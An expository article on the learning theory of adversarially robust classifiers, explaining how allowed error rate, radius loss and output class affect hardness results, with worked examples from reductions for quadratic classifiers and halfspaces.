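# Weak and strong robust learning: how the allowed error rate changes the difficulty of training robust classifiers

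## What a robust learner promises, and where the error rate enters

A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for a message. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. With images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. The common defence for neural networks is adversarial training, in which an attack searches for altered inputs that the network misclassifies, and the network trains on those. Learning theorists study the more basic question of which families of classifiers allow an efficient algorithm to find a robust member from data, and whether the task gets easier if the algorithm may fail on some share of the inputs.

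The allowed error rate greatly affects how hard it is to train a robust classifier in some cases, and has no effect in others. Telling these cases apart requires careful definitions, because researchers use the same few terms for quite different requirements.

### Robust error on five points

Suppose inputs are numbers on a line, and a threshold classifier labels every number at or above its threshold t positive and every number below it negative. There are five data points. The true label is negative for 1, 2 and 4, and positive for 7 and 9. An adversary may move each point by at most r, the perturbation radius, before the classifier labels it.

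| Classifier | Ordinary mistakes | Robust mistakes, r = 1 | Robust mistakes, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| t = 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| t = 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| always "negative" | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With t = 4.5 the classifier gets all five points right, but at r = 1 the adversary can move the point 4 to 5 and change the classifier's answer to "positive", which counts as one robust mistake. A point the classifier already gets wrong is also a robust mistake, since the adversary can leave it where it is, so robust error is never below ordinary error.

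The robust error of a classifier is the probability that a random input can be moved a distance of at most r to a place where the classifier's answer differs from the true label. For images, researchers mostly measure this distance by the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), and for strings of bits, they count the flipped bits.

At r = 1, the threshold 5.5 makes no robust mistakes. This case is realizable, meaning that the class under study contains a classifier with zero robust error. At r = 2, the case is no longer realizable, because the adversary can move both the negative point 4 and the positive point 7 to 5.5, and no classifier of any kind can label 5.5 correctly for both.

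### Strong and weak learners

A learner is an algorithm that receives labelled examples, drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and outputs a classifier. The standard model, due to Leslie Valiant (1984), is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". In this model, a target classifier from a known class produces the labels. The learner is given an allowed error ε and a failure probability η, and with probability at least 1 − η its output must have ordinary error at most ε on fresh inputs. The guarantee is distribution-free, meaning it must hold for every distribution of inputs. An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/η and the input size n.

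The robust versions of strong and weak learning replace ordinary error with robust error. A strong robust learner reaches robust error at most ε for every ε above zero, in time polynomial in 1/ε and n. A weak robust learner only has to reach one fixed constant, say 1/4. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) defines the strong learner by the same error condition and assumes a target with robust error zero.

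Suppose the distribution picks each of the five points with probability 1/5. The robust error is then a multiple of 1/5, so a learner with ε = 1/10 must make no robust mistakes, while a weak learner with the constant 1/4 may make one and could stop at t = 4.5. On any list of N equally likely points, an ε below 1/N rules out robust mistakes, and the strong learner still has only polynomial time in N to avoid them all. If only a few points out of a thousand are hard to classify robustly, a weak learner can ignore them because it may get up to 250 wrong, but a strong learner with ε below 1/1000 must get them right.

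### Which label the adversary has to beat

The definition above compares the classifier's answer on the moved point with the label of the original point. A rival definition compares that answer with the true label of the moved point. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) study both in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, calling the first "constant in the ball" and the second "exact in the ball".

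The two definitions can disagree in either direction. Suppose the true rule on the line is the threshold 5.5 and r = 2. A classifier identical to the true rule makes two robust mistakes by the original-label definition, on the points 4 and 7, but none by the moved-label definition, because a 4 that has moved to 6 really is positive. Now suppose the true rule is the threshold 4.5, the classifier uses 5.5, and r = 1. The classifier is perfect by the original-label definition but makes a mistake by the moved-label definition, since the adversary can move 4 to 4.8, where the truth is positive and the classifier answers negative.

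Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the moved-label definition because of cases like the parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd or even. Flipping a single chosen bit changes the true answer, so under the original-label definition every parity function that depends on at least one bit has robust error 1 even when measured against itself.

Under their choice, almost nothing is learnable without assumptions on the distribution. In their simplest case, one candidate target copies the first bit of the input and the other copies the second. The two bits always agree under the distribution, so no amount of data can tell the targets apart. Flipping one of the bits makes the targets disagree, so near every input, any classifier the learner outputs is wrong for at least one of them. The expected robust error is therefore at least 1/2 for one of the two targets,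 however much computing power the learner has. They extend the argument to every class of functions on bit strings except those that contain a single function, or two functions that differ on every input.

The original-label definition is practical because it refers only to the classifier and a labelled example, and it still makes sense when no target exists. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) uses it, and so do Blum and colleagues for their strong learners. From here on, "robust error" means error against the original label.

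### The baseline that costs nothing

The last row of the table shows a trivial classifier that gives every input the same label. No perturbation can change its output, so its robust error equals its ordinary error at every radius. That error is 1/2 if half the inputs are positive, but if only one input in ten is positive, a classifier that always predicts "negative" has robust error 1/10 despite having learned only which label is more common.

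A robust error rate therefore means little without the balance of the labels. A robust error of 0.3 beats the constant classifier's 0.5 on balanced data, but if only 20% of the examples are positive, it is worse than the 0.2 achieved by always answering "negative". For a distribution-free learner, the baseline is 1/2, because the guarantee must also cover balanced distributions. Restricting the learner's output to a particular class rarely removes this baseline. For example, halfspaces (linear classifiers, the sign of a linear function of the input) and quadratic classifiers (the sign of a polynomial of degree at most 2) both include the constant classifiers.

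The trivial classifier also complicates hardness proofs. Awasthi and colleagues note that checking whether a given quadratic classifier is robust around a given point is computationally hard, but that this alone does not prove that learning is hard. On a distribution with a single point, the learner can skip the check and output a classifier that assigns that point's label everywhere. A hardness proof for learning therefore needs a data set on which such shortcuts fail.

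### Three uses of "weak"

Awasthi and colleagues use "weak robust learning" to mean that the learner may err on a constant fraction of inputs. Their hardness result for quadratic classifiers holds for every constant error rate below 1/4.

The word "weak" has an older meaning in work on boosting, a procedure that combines many mediocre classifiers into a good one. There, a weak learner has accuracy slightly better than 1/2, which in robust terms means a robust error below 1/2 by some fixed margin. A learner with robust error 0.4 on every distribution would be weak in this sense, and a theorem about constants below 1/4 does not directly rule it out.

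Blum and colleagues call a learner barely robust if its output is robust on only a small share β of the inputs. With β = 10%, for example, the classifier's robust error may be as high as 90%, far worse than the trivial classifier's 50% on balanced data. A barely robust learner is still useful because its output must also have low ordinary error. Without that condition, a trivial classifier would qualify, since its answer stays constant around every input and the definition only requires this for a share β of them. For that share, the answer must stay constant within twice the radius at which the final classifier should be robust.

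"Weak robust learning is hard" can be true in one of these senses and an open question in another, so each use of "weak" below includes its constant.

### Five demands that can move separately

The error rate is only one of the things a robust learner promises. The others can be stricter or looser independently of it.

| Demand | Strict form | Relaxed form |
|---|---|---|
| Error | every ε above zero | one fixed constant |
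| Radius | output robust at the full radius r | output robust only at r divided by a factor, the radius loss |
| Output class | proper: the output is a member of the class under study | improper: the output may be any efficient classifier |
| Distributions | distribution-free | one fixed distribution, or a limited family |
| Realizability | agnostic: no perfect classifier need exist | realizable: the class contains one with robust error zero |

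An agnostic learner cannot guarantee robust error near zero, so its guarantee is relative to OPT, the robust error of the best classifier in the class. On the five points at r = 2, OPT is 1/5, attained by the threshold 4.5, so a strong agnostic learner for thresholds must achieve robust error of at most 1/5 + ε. A realizable learner has no guarantee on this data because OPT is above zero.

Every relaxation in the table makes the learner's job easier, so with everything else fixed, an algorithm that meets a strict demand also meets the relaxed one in the same row, and a hardness proof for the relaxed demand also applies to the strict one. These implications do not hold between rows. For example, a proof that no efficient learner reaches robust error 1/4 at the full radius does not settle what is possible at half the radius, and an algorithm that succeeds at half the radius does not settle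 whether one exists for the full radius. For this reason, Awasthi and colleagues include the loss of radius in their definition of learning. They assume that a perfect classifier exists at radius r and ask how much smaller the output classifier's radius must be for the learner to run in polynomial time.

The set of classifiers a learner may output can matter more than the error rate it is allowed. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, constructs a class that no proper learner can learn robustly, even in the realizable case. The class is very simple by the usual measure, since its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way, is at most 1. Yet for any proper learner and any number of examples, there is a distribution on which the learner's output has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.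 A proper learner therefore can't guarantee even a constant error of 1/10 with high probability. Montasser shows that an improper learner, which may output a classifier outside the class, can succeed for every class of finite VC dimension. It trains an ensemble on adaptively chosen subsets of the data and takes a majority vote, but it may need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

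The radius a learner can tolerate also depends on the distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues study monotone conjunctions, rules that answer "positive" when all of some chosen bits equal one, using the moved-label definition of error. Without assumptions on the distribution, every learner fails against an adversary who flips one bit. Under the uniform distribution, and others that give neighbouring inputs similar probabilities, learning succeeds if the number of flipped bits is at most proportional to log n. If it grows faster than log n, every learner with polynomially many examples fails even on the uniform distribution. In their proof, the expected robust error stays above 0.1 for a suitable target, so relaxing the allowed error to a constant like 1/20 does not help.

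### What counts as evidence of hardness

In these examples the learner fails because it has too little data. More often, the data would be enough, but learning from it would take too much computing time. Nobody can yet prove outright that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the evidence for this comes in three forms.

NP-hardness proofs rest on the mildest assumption, which is that NP and RP differ. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and RP is the class that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with errors on one side only. Nearly all computer scientists believe that the two differ. The proof translates a hard problem into a data set on which either some classifier in the class has robust error zero or every classifier in the class has robust error above ε. An efficient learner that outputs a robust member of the class, or reports failure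 when it finds none, would distinguish the two cases and so solve the hard problem. If the assumption holds, no such learner exists. The
 proof does not exclude improper learners, because a classifier from outside the class might be robust in both cases, and finding one would not distinguish them. The data sets are also worst cases built for the proof, and the hardness may well not extend to easier distributions.

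Cryptographic evidence needs a stronger assumption, typically that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, but it also covers improper learners. Gourdeau and colleagues give a construction that needs only a weaker assumption, that some class is hard to learn in the ordinary PAC sense. They copy each bit of the input 2k + 1 times and append the correct label as one extra bit. Ordinary learning becomes trivial because the classifier can read the label off the last bit. An adversary who may flip k bits can corrupt that bit but cannot change the majority in any block of copies. A robust classifier therefore has to work out the label from the original bits, so a robust learner would solve the original hard problem. A modest number of examples contains enough information for robust learning here, so the only difficulty is computing time.

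This kind of evidence is limited by how artificial the task is. Awasthi and colleagues note that earlier cryptographic constructions leave open whether natural classes of functions are robustly learnable without any loss of radius.

Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms need no unproven assumption, but they apply only to a restricted kind of learner. A statistical query algorithm learns from averages over the data, such as the share of positive inputs whose third bit is one, which are correct up to a small tolerance, and it has no access to individual examples. Many standard methods work this way, including versions of gradient descent that average over large batches. A lower bound shows that any such algorithm needs too many queries or too precise answers. It does not rule out algorithms that use individual examples. For instance, Gaussian elimination quickly learns parity functions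 from clean examples, while statistical query algorithms provably cannot learn them efficiently.

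## Quadratic classifiers when almost no errors are allowed

Without an adversary, quadratic classifiers are easy to learn. At a training point such as (2, 3), a quadratic polynomial ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂² + dx₁ + ex₂ + f takes the value 4a + 6b + 9c + 2d + 3e + f, which is linear in the six unknown coefficients. Each example therefore gives one linear inequality, and a linear program finds coefficients that satisfy all of them. With n variables there are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, so the size of the program and the number of examples required grow only polynomially with n.

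A classifier that fits the examples may not be robust. In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) note that polynomial classifiers, which regression methods produce, can change their answer within distance r of a constant fraction of inputs, even when r is far below 1. A robust learner therefore has to impose robustness as a separate requirement.

Awasthi and colleagues study how much harder the task becomes when almost no errors are allowed. They assume that the adversary can change each coordinate by at most r and that some quadratic classifier has robust error zero. Their NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that the second assumption requires a margin between points with opposite labels. Dutta (2020), in *Learning under Adversarial Resilience*, puts this margin at 2r, so any two such points must differ by at least 2r in some coordinate.

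### Halfspaces stay easy

A halfspace classifies a point by the sign of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The adversary's best move is easy to find, since it shifts every coordinate by r in the direction that pushes this value toward the wrong sign. At a positive point, this lowers the value by r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With w = (3, −1), b = −1 and r = 0.1, for example, the value at the positive point (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.6. A learner can therefore require every example to be on the correct side by a margin of at least r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The absolute values require a few extra variables, but the problem is still a linear program.

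Halfspaces thus have an efficient strong robust learner in the realizable case, with no radius loss. To bound the number of examples needed, Awasthi and colleagues use an earlier result that the adversary does not raise the VC dimension of halfspaces. Their argument also works for other norms. Montasser generalizes beyond norms to any perturbation set with an efficient separation oracle, a routine that finds a hyperplane between the set and any point outside it.

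For quadratic classifiers, finding the adversary's best perturbation is already NP-hard. Suppose the polynomial contains a term yᵀAy, where A is a symmetric matrix with zeros on its diagonal. Over the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, this term reaches its maximum at one of the 2ⁿ corners. If A has the entry −1 for every edge of a graph and 0 elsewhere, the signs of a corner's coordinates split the vertices into two groups, and a corner that maximizes the term gives a split with the most edges between the groups. Finding such a split is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard.

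Hard checking alone does not make learning hard, as the previous section explained, so the proof needs data that leave the learner no choice.

### Pinning the classifier down

The basic reduction of Awasthi and colleagues starts from the problem of deciding, for such a matrix A and a number β, whether the maximum of yᵀAy over the cube is below or above β. They add one coordinate z to the n coordinates of x and consider the classifier sgn(z − xᵀAx), which labels points above the surface z = xᵀAx positive and points below it negative. They then build a list of labelled points on which only this quadratic classifier can be robust, and only if the maximum is below β.

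Suppose xᵀAx = 2x₁x₂, whose maximum over the square is 2, and r = 0.1. The construction starts from a point on the surface z = 2x₁x₂, such as (3, 2, 12), where 2x₁x₂ increases with both x₁ and x₂. Lowering x₁ and x₂ by 0.1 and raising z by 0.1 gives (2.9, 1.9, 12.1), which lies above the surface and gets a positive label. Making the opposite changes to (3, 2, 12) gives (3.1, 2.1, 11.9), which lies below the surface and gets a negative label. In general, each xᵢ moves in the direction that decreases xᵀAx for the positive point and in the direction that increases it for the negative point.

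The two labelled points differ by exactly 2r in every coordinate, so the boxes that the adversary can reach from them touch only at one corner, the midpoint (3, 2, 12). A polynomial that is robust at both points is nonnegative inside one box and negative inside the other, so by continuity it must be zero at the midpoint. This requires the adversary to move each coordinate by strictly less than r. With moves of exactly r, it could bring both points to the midpoint, and no classifier could be robust at both. If the points differed by 2r in only some coordinates, the boxes would share an edge or a face, and the decision boundary would have to contain all of it, which a curved surface generally cannot do.

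The intended classifier also has to be robust at every pair, but some midpoints give pairs where it is not. For the midpoint (0.05, 0.05, 0.005), the construction gives the positive point (−0.05, −0.05, 0.105). The adversary can move this point to just short of (−0.15, −0.15, 0.005), where 2x₁x₂ is 0.045, well above the point's height of 0.005. This happens because the surface bends too much inside the box. To avoid it, Awasthi and colleagues draw the x-coordinates of the midpoints from a wide Gaussian distribution with standard deviation proportional to r·n^(3/2)·m, where m is the number of pairs. With high probability, the slope of the surface then outweighs its curvature in every box.

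The polynomial must be zero at each midpoint, which gives one linear equation in its coefficients. In the example, a quadratic polynomial in three variables has ten coefficients, so nine independent equations determine it up to a constant factor. Since z − 2x₁x₂ satisfies all of them, only its multiples remain. The labels rule out negative multiples, and positive ones define the same classifier. For general n, more than (n + 1)² pairs are enough. Choosing the midpoints at random makes the equations independent, because a polynomial that is not zero everywhere on the surface has probability zero of being zero at a random Gaussian point on it.

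The last point on the list, which is used to test the classifier, has a positive label and lies at x = 0 and height z = t, where t = r²β + r. The adversary can lower the height to t − r = r²β. It can also raise xᵀAx to r²M, where M is the maximum of xᵀAx over the cube, because a quadratic term scales with the square of the box's width. The worst value of z − xᵀAx is therefore r²(β − M).

| | β = 3 | β = 1 |
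|---|---|---|
| Height t of the test point | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Lowest height in the box | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Highest value of 2x₁x₂ in the box | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Worst value of z − 2x₁x₂ | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Robust at the test point? | yes | no |

For β = 1, the adversary moves the test point close to (0.1, 0.1, 0.01), which lies below the surface. The only candidate fails there, so no quadratic classifier is robust on the whole list. For β = 3, the candidate passes. An algorithm that decides whether a robust quadratic classifier exists for such a list would therefore also decide whether the maximum is below β.

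The random midpoints are one reason the proof assumes NP ≠ RP instead of P ≠ NP. If the maximum is below β, an unlucky draw can make the intended classifier fail at one of the pairs, but if the maximum is above β, then with probability 1 the draw gives a list that has no robust classifier. So errors can occur in only one of the two cases, as the definition of RP requires.

### One point among N

Awasthi and colleagues turn the list into a learning problem by using the uniform distribution over its N points and running the learner with ε = 1/(2N), which rules out any robust mistake. Since N grows like n², a strong learner still finishes in polynomial time.

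If the allowed error is 1/N or more, the argument fails. The coefficients of z − xᵀAx are easy to compute by matching up the pairs, taking their midpoints and solving the linear equations. Assuming the draw of midpoints was good, the resulting classifier is robust on both points of every pair, whatever the maximum is. Its only possible robust mistake is at the test point, so a learner that is allowed one mistake can return it without determining anything about the maximum.

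In the example with n = 2, ten pairs and the test point make 21 points, so a classifier allowed 5% error can already get the test point wrong. With n = 100, the list has at least 10,202 pairs, and the test point carries less than 0.005% of the probability. For any fixed error rate, however small, this data set becomes easy once n is large enough. Awasthi and colleagues therefore need a different data set, described in the next section, to extend the hardness result to constant error rates below 1/4.

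The proof also depends on what the learner does when no robust classifier exists. The classifier z − xᵀAx is easy to compute whether or not a robust classifier exists, so receiving it from the learner gives no information about the maximum. The hard part is knowing whether it is robust at the test point. Awasthi and colleagues therefore state the consequence for algorithms that always either output a robust classifier or declare failure. A realizable learner that never has to declare failure could always return z − xᵀAx on this list and keep its guarantee, because if a robust classifier exists, it is z − xᵀAx. The basic reduction therefore shows that learning is hard when the learner must reliably report failure, but it does not rule out an efficient learner without such a report.

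### Giving up some of the radius

The task becomes easier with a radius loss γ, meaning the learner's output only has to be robust at radius r/γ. Awasthi and colleagues give an efficient strong learner for quadratic classifiers with γ proportional to √log n. The learner relies on an approximate attack that, given a classifier and a point, either finds a damaging move of size at most γr or certifies that no move of size at most r does any damage.

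To attack a given point, the adversary has to maximize a quadratic polynomial g(d) over moves d = (d₁, …, dₙ) in the box where every |dᵢ| ≤ r. If the maximum is positive, the adversary can change the classifier's answer. Approximation algorithms for such problems usually stay inside the box and accept a value below the maximum, so they could miss an attack. In the example with β = 1, the adversary has to raise 2x₁x₂ above 0.01 and can reach at most 0.02, so a method that guarantees only a third of the maximum might not find an attack. Awasthi and colleagues instead require a value at least as high as the maximum in the box, but allow the move to leave the box.

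The search for such a move uses a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over the inner products of vectors, which standard methods solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. The program replaces each number dᵢ with a vector uᵢ of length at most r, and each product dᵢdⱼ with the inner product of uᵢ and uⱼ. A unit vector u₀ replaces the number 1, so each dᵢ in a linear term becomes the inner product of uᵢ and u₀. Every ordinary move d corresponds to the vectors uᵢ = dᵢu₀, which give the polynomial the same value. The optimum of the program is therefore at least as high as the true maximum, so if the optimum is negative, the point is certainly robust.

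The optimum of the semidefinite program can also be strictly higher than the true maximum. One example is the classifier sgn(z − p(x)) with p(x) = −2(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃), the Max-Cut polynomial of a triangle. At a corner of the box, at least two of the three coordinates have the same sign, so with r = 0.1 the highest value of p is 0.02. The semidefinite program replaces the coordinates with vectors, and three vectors of length 0.1 at angles of 120° have pairwise inner products of −0.005, which gives 0.03. The adversary can lower a positive point at x = 0 from height 0.125 to 0.025, so the point is robust by a margin of 0.005. The semidefinite program cannot certify it because 0.025 is below 0.03.

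In such a case the algorithm rounds the vectors to a move. It splits each uᵢ into a part along u₀, which it keeps as a fixed number, and a part perpendicular to u₀, which it multiplies with a random Gaussian vector. In the triangle example, a draw might change the three x-coordinates by 0.12, −0.16 and 0.04, while the height drops by exactly 0.1. Then p is 0.0416, which is above 0.025, so the classifier's answer changes. The algorithm has found an attack, but it moves one coordinate by 1.6 times r.

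The rounding works in general for two reasons. First, the average product of two rounded coordinates equals the inner product of their vectors, so the polynomial's average value equals the program's optimum. Second, each rounded coordinate is a fixed part of size at most r plus a Gaussian number with standard deviation at most r, so the largest of the n coordinates is very likely to be below a constant times r√log n. A quadratic polynomial of Gaussian numbers is at least its average with some constant probability, so a few repetitions will find a good draw with high probability.

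### From the attack to a learner

Awasthi and colleagues again use the inequalities on the coefficients to learn a classifier. Robustness at one training point requires the correct sign at every point of the box around it. This gives infinitely many inequalities, but each is linear in the coefficients, so the set of solutions is convex. The ellipsoid method can search such a set without a complete list of the inequalities. It keeps a region that contains every solution and tests the coefficients at the region's centre. If they violate an inequality, that one inequality is enough to shrink the region.

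The learner gets these inequalities by running the approximate attack around every training point with radius r/γ instead of r. Any damaging move the attack finds then has size at most γ · r/γ = r, so a classifier that is robust at radius r satisfies the corresponding inequality and no cut removes it. When the attack finds nothing at any training point, the semidefinite program has certified that the current classifier is robust at radius r/γ on all of them. With a number of examples roughly proportional to n²/ε², the robust error on fresh inputs at that radius is at most ε.

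This learner is strong, and it nearly provides the failure report that the basic reduction relies on. The search ends with either a certified classifier or a region too small to contain a solution. In the second case, no quadratic classifier is robust at radius r on the training points with any slack.

The radius loss grows slowly with the number of coordinates, n. For 28 by 28 greyscale images, n is 784 and √log n is about 2.6, while for 224 by 224 colour images, n is 150,528 and √log n is about 3.5. The actual loss also includes a constant factor. Even without it, a loss of 3.5 would mean that a perfect classifier at radius 0.1 yields a guarantee only at radius 0.029.

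Awasthi and colleagues leave degrees above 2 open. Their framework covers polynomials of any fixed degree, given an approximate attack, but the known approximation algorithms for degrees above 2 handle only homogeneous polynomials, in which every term has the same degree. Centring a polynomial on a training point creates terms of lower degree, so these algorithms do not apply. For two-layer neural networks, the same technique gives an attack, which Awasthi and colleagues tested on images of digits, but it does not directly give a learner because the set of robust networks is not convex.

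### How much radius must be lost

Awasthi and colleagues derive their lower bound on the radius loss from the hardness of quadratic programming, a harder version of the matrix question. Suppose it is NP-hard to distinguish matrices whose maximum is below β from matrices whose maximum is above Kβ, for some factor K greater than 1. They state that in this case, unless NP = RP, no efficient learner that outputs a robust classifier or reports failure can have a radius loss much smaller than √K.

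The square root comes from the test point. With r = 1/β, the test point's height t = r²β + r is 2r. The classifier is again sgn(z − xᵀAx). If the maximum is below β, the adversary can raise xᵀAx only to a value below r²β = r and lower the height only to r, so the classifier is robust at the full radius. If the maximum is above Kβ, an adversary limited to a box of radius r/γ can still raise xᵀAx above r²Kβ/γ² = rK/γ² while keeping the height below 2r. The classifier can then be robust only if K/γ² is less than 2, so γ must exceed √(K/2). With K = 8, a classifier that is robust at more than half the radius exists only in the first case, so a learner with a radius loss below 2 would tell the cases apart.

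The pairs from the basic reduction no longer determine the classifier, because at radius r/γ their boxes do not touch and the boundary can pass anywhere through the gap. Awasthi and colleagues replace them with O(n²) points whose labels alone restrict the coefficients. Dutta explains the idea in a simpler case, where the learner may only output classifiers of the form sgn(z − xᵀA′x), up to a change of sign. For every nonzero entry of A, there is a point x at which xᵀAx is approximately 1 or −1. A positive label at height 2 above this point keeps the corresponding entry of A′ below about twice the size of the entry of A. A second point, with x twice as large and height 1, forces the entry of A′ to have the same sign as the entry of A and at least about a quarter of its size. The full proof adds points that keep the remaining coefficients small.

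Both versions of the proof next conclude, without argument, that if A′ is close to A in this sense, the maxima of the two quadratic forms differ by at most a constant factor. This is false in general. For example, let 60% of the off-diagonal entries of A be 1 and the rest −1, placed at random. Setting every yᵢ to 1 gives a value of about 0.2n². If the positive entries shrink to 2/3, which is consistent with the labels, the entries average out to zero and the maximum grows only like n^(3/2). The ratio between the two maxima therefore grows without bound as n increases. More closely spaced points might repair the proof, but as printed it does not establish the lower bound. The basic reduction avoids this problem because it determines the coefficients exactly.

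If the lower bound holds, the gap between it and the algorithm's guarantee depends on how hard quadratic programming is to approximate. Awasthi and colleagues cite a 2005 proof that approximation within a factor of (log n)^c is hard for some constant c > 0. The proof assumes that NP problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms, which are slightly slower than polynomial ones. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. The best known efficient approximation algorithm achieves a factor proportional to log n. The radius loss of the best efficient learner would then lie between roughly (log n)^(c/2) and √log n.

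These bounds may be far apart, since c could be small. If c were 0.1, the lower bound for a million coordinates would be about 1.1 and the upper bound about 3.7, ignoring constant factors. The two would match, up to a constant, only if quadratic programming were hard to approximate within any factor below order log n, which nobody has proved. Some evidence suggests that the upper bound is hard to improve with these methods. An approximate attack with a smaller loss than √log n would give a better approximation algorithm for quadratic programming. Finding one is a major open problem, and known examples suggest that semidefinite programs cannot approximate quadratic programming within a factor better than log n.

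The lower bound on the radius loss again requires the learner to run with ε = 1/(2N). For constant error rates, Awasthi and colleagues claim hardness only at the full radius, so even a small loss of radius might make learning with a constant error easy.

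## Quadratic classifiers when a constant share of errors is allowed

A learner allowed to misclassify a fixed share of inputs can ignore the one test point on which the basic reduction depends. Awasthi and colleagues therefore change the data so that ignoring points no longer helps. Their new theorem covers quadratic classifiers at the full radius r, with ε constant as n grows. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish distributions on which some quadratic classifier has robust error zero from distributions on which every quadratic classifier has robust error above ε.

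### Three ranges for ε

The sources give different ranges for ε. In the conference version, Awasthi and colleagues state the result for every ε below 1/4. In the full version, they give the same range in the theorem for distributions, but in the appendix they derive that theorem from a statement about lists of points that covers every ε below 2/7. The proof of that statement assumes only that ε is below 1/3. Dutta repeats all three figures in his thesis without explaining why they differ.

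The proof works for every constant below 1/3 once n is large enough, so it does not need the two smaller figures. Replacing a list with the uniform distribution over it does not weaken the result.

### Copies of the test point and spare pairs

In the basic reduction, pairs of points force the decision boundary onto the surface z = xᵀAx. The test point then shows whether the maximum M of xᵀAx over the cube is below a given number β. A learner that is allowed errors can avoid these constraints by making an error on the test point, or on one point in each of so many pairs that the remaining pairs no longer determine the boundary.

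To block both, Awasthi and colleagues put n³ copies of the test point on the list and raise the number of pairs from about n² to n³. Each pair contributes two points, so the list then has 3n³ points. The copies can be identical, or they can differ very slightly to make the points distinct.

A classifier is robust at all of the identical copies of the test point or at none of them, so one that fails at the test point fails on a third of the list. A learner with ε below 1/3 must therefore return a classifier that is robust there. In effect, the test point has probability 1/3, compared with 1/N in the basic reduction.

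Each mistake can also break at most one pair, removing that pair's constraint on the boundary. The learner may make at most 3εn³ mistakes, so at least (1 − 3ε)n³ pairs stay intact. Since (n + 1)² intact pairs are enough to determine the boundary, the remaining pairs still determine it when n is large.

If M is above β, no quadratic classifier has robust error at most ε. The intact pairs would force such a classifier to be z − xᵀAx, and it would also have to be robust at the test point, where z − xᵀAx is not. If M is below β and the random draw of midpoints was good, z − xᵀAx makes no robust mistakes on the whole list.

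The learner sees the data before it decides which pairs to break, so the midpoints must determine the boundary for every choice of intact pairs. With n = 10, there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to choose 121 pairs out of 1,000. The proof still holds because each choice fails with probability exactly zero when the midpoints come from a Gaussian distribution. On a real computer, rounding makes this probability not quite zero, but a number of digits polynomial in n keeps the total failure probability over all choices small.

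### The count for n = 10

With n = 10, the list has 1,000 copies of the test point and 1,000 pairs, which makes 3,000 points. A learner with ε = 1/4 may make 750 mistakes. That is too few to cover all 1,000 copies of the test point, so it still has to be robust there. Even if each mistake falls in a different pair, 250 pairs contain no mistakes.

| Allowed error ε | Mistakes allowed | Copies of the test point left, at least | Intact pairs, at least |
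|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 750 | 250 | 250 |
| 2/7 | 857 | 143 | 143 |
| 0.3 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/3 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The proof requires (n + 1)² = 121 intact pairs, so it covers the first two rows. With a more careful count, 77 intact pairs are enough, which also covers the row for 0.3. This is because a quadratic polynomial in the 11 variables has 78 coefficients, and 77 independent equations determine them up to a common factor. At ε = 1/3 the learner can misclassify every copy of the test point, so the argument fails completely.

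Using n³ pairs lets the same construction work for every constant ε below 1/3. For a fixed ε, any number of pairs above (n + 1)²/(1 − 3ε) works, with equally many copies of the test point. For ε = 1/4, slightly more than 4(n + 1)² of each is enough.

### Where the limit of 1/3 comes from

The proportions of the list matter more than its size. Suppose copies of the test point make up a share s of the list and the pairs make up the rest. A learner that gets the test point wrong has an error rate of s, while one that gets one point in every pair wrong has an error rate of (1 − s)/2. The learner can choose either option, so the argument works only for ε below the smaller of the two rates. The best choice is s = 1/3, which makes both rates 1/3.

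Other proportions give exactly the smaller figures in the published statements. If copies of the test point make up half the list, the limit is 1/4, and if they make up 3/7 of it, the limit is 2/7. These figures may be left over from earlier drafts that used different proportions, but Awasthi and colleagues do not say so.

The limit of 1/3 is also the error rate of a classifier that answers "positive" everywhere. Awasthi and colleagues do not mention this, but it follows from their counts. All copies of the test point are positive, and each pair has one positive and one negative point, so the list has 2n³ positive points and n³ negative ones. This classifier is therefore wrong on exactly one third of the list, whatever the radius. For n = 10, it makes 1,000 mistakes on 3,000 points.

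On this data, then, the hardness result covers every constant error rate that beats the trivial classifier. For any given n, a narrow band just below 1/3 remains uncovered, and it shrinks as n grows. Counting coefficients shows that the argument covers up to 923 mistakes for n = 10, an error of 0.308, and an error of up to 0.3316 for n = 100.

The classifier z − xᵀAx also has a robust error of 1/3 when M is above β, since its only robust mistakes are at the test point. It labels every unperturbed point on the list correctly, so its ordinary error is zero. Robust error alone does not distinguish it from a classifier that ignores its input.

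### Balanced data

The match with the trivial classifier depends on the list having twice as many positive points as negative ones. A learner with robust error 0.4 on every distribution would beat guessing on balanced data. But on the list above, it could achieve that error by labeling every point positive, so the theorem does not rule it out.

Adding n³ easy negative points far below the surface would balance the list, but the hardness would then stop at an error rate of 1/4 instead of 1/3. The trivial classifier would be wrong on half of the 4n³ points. However, z − xᵀAx classifies all the new points correctly, so its mistakes at the test point would make up only a quarter of the list, and a learner can always return it.

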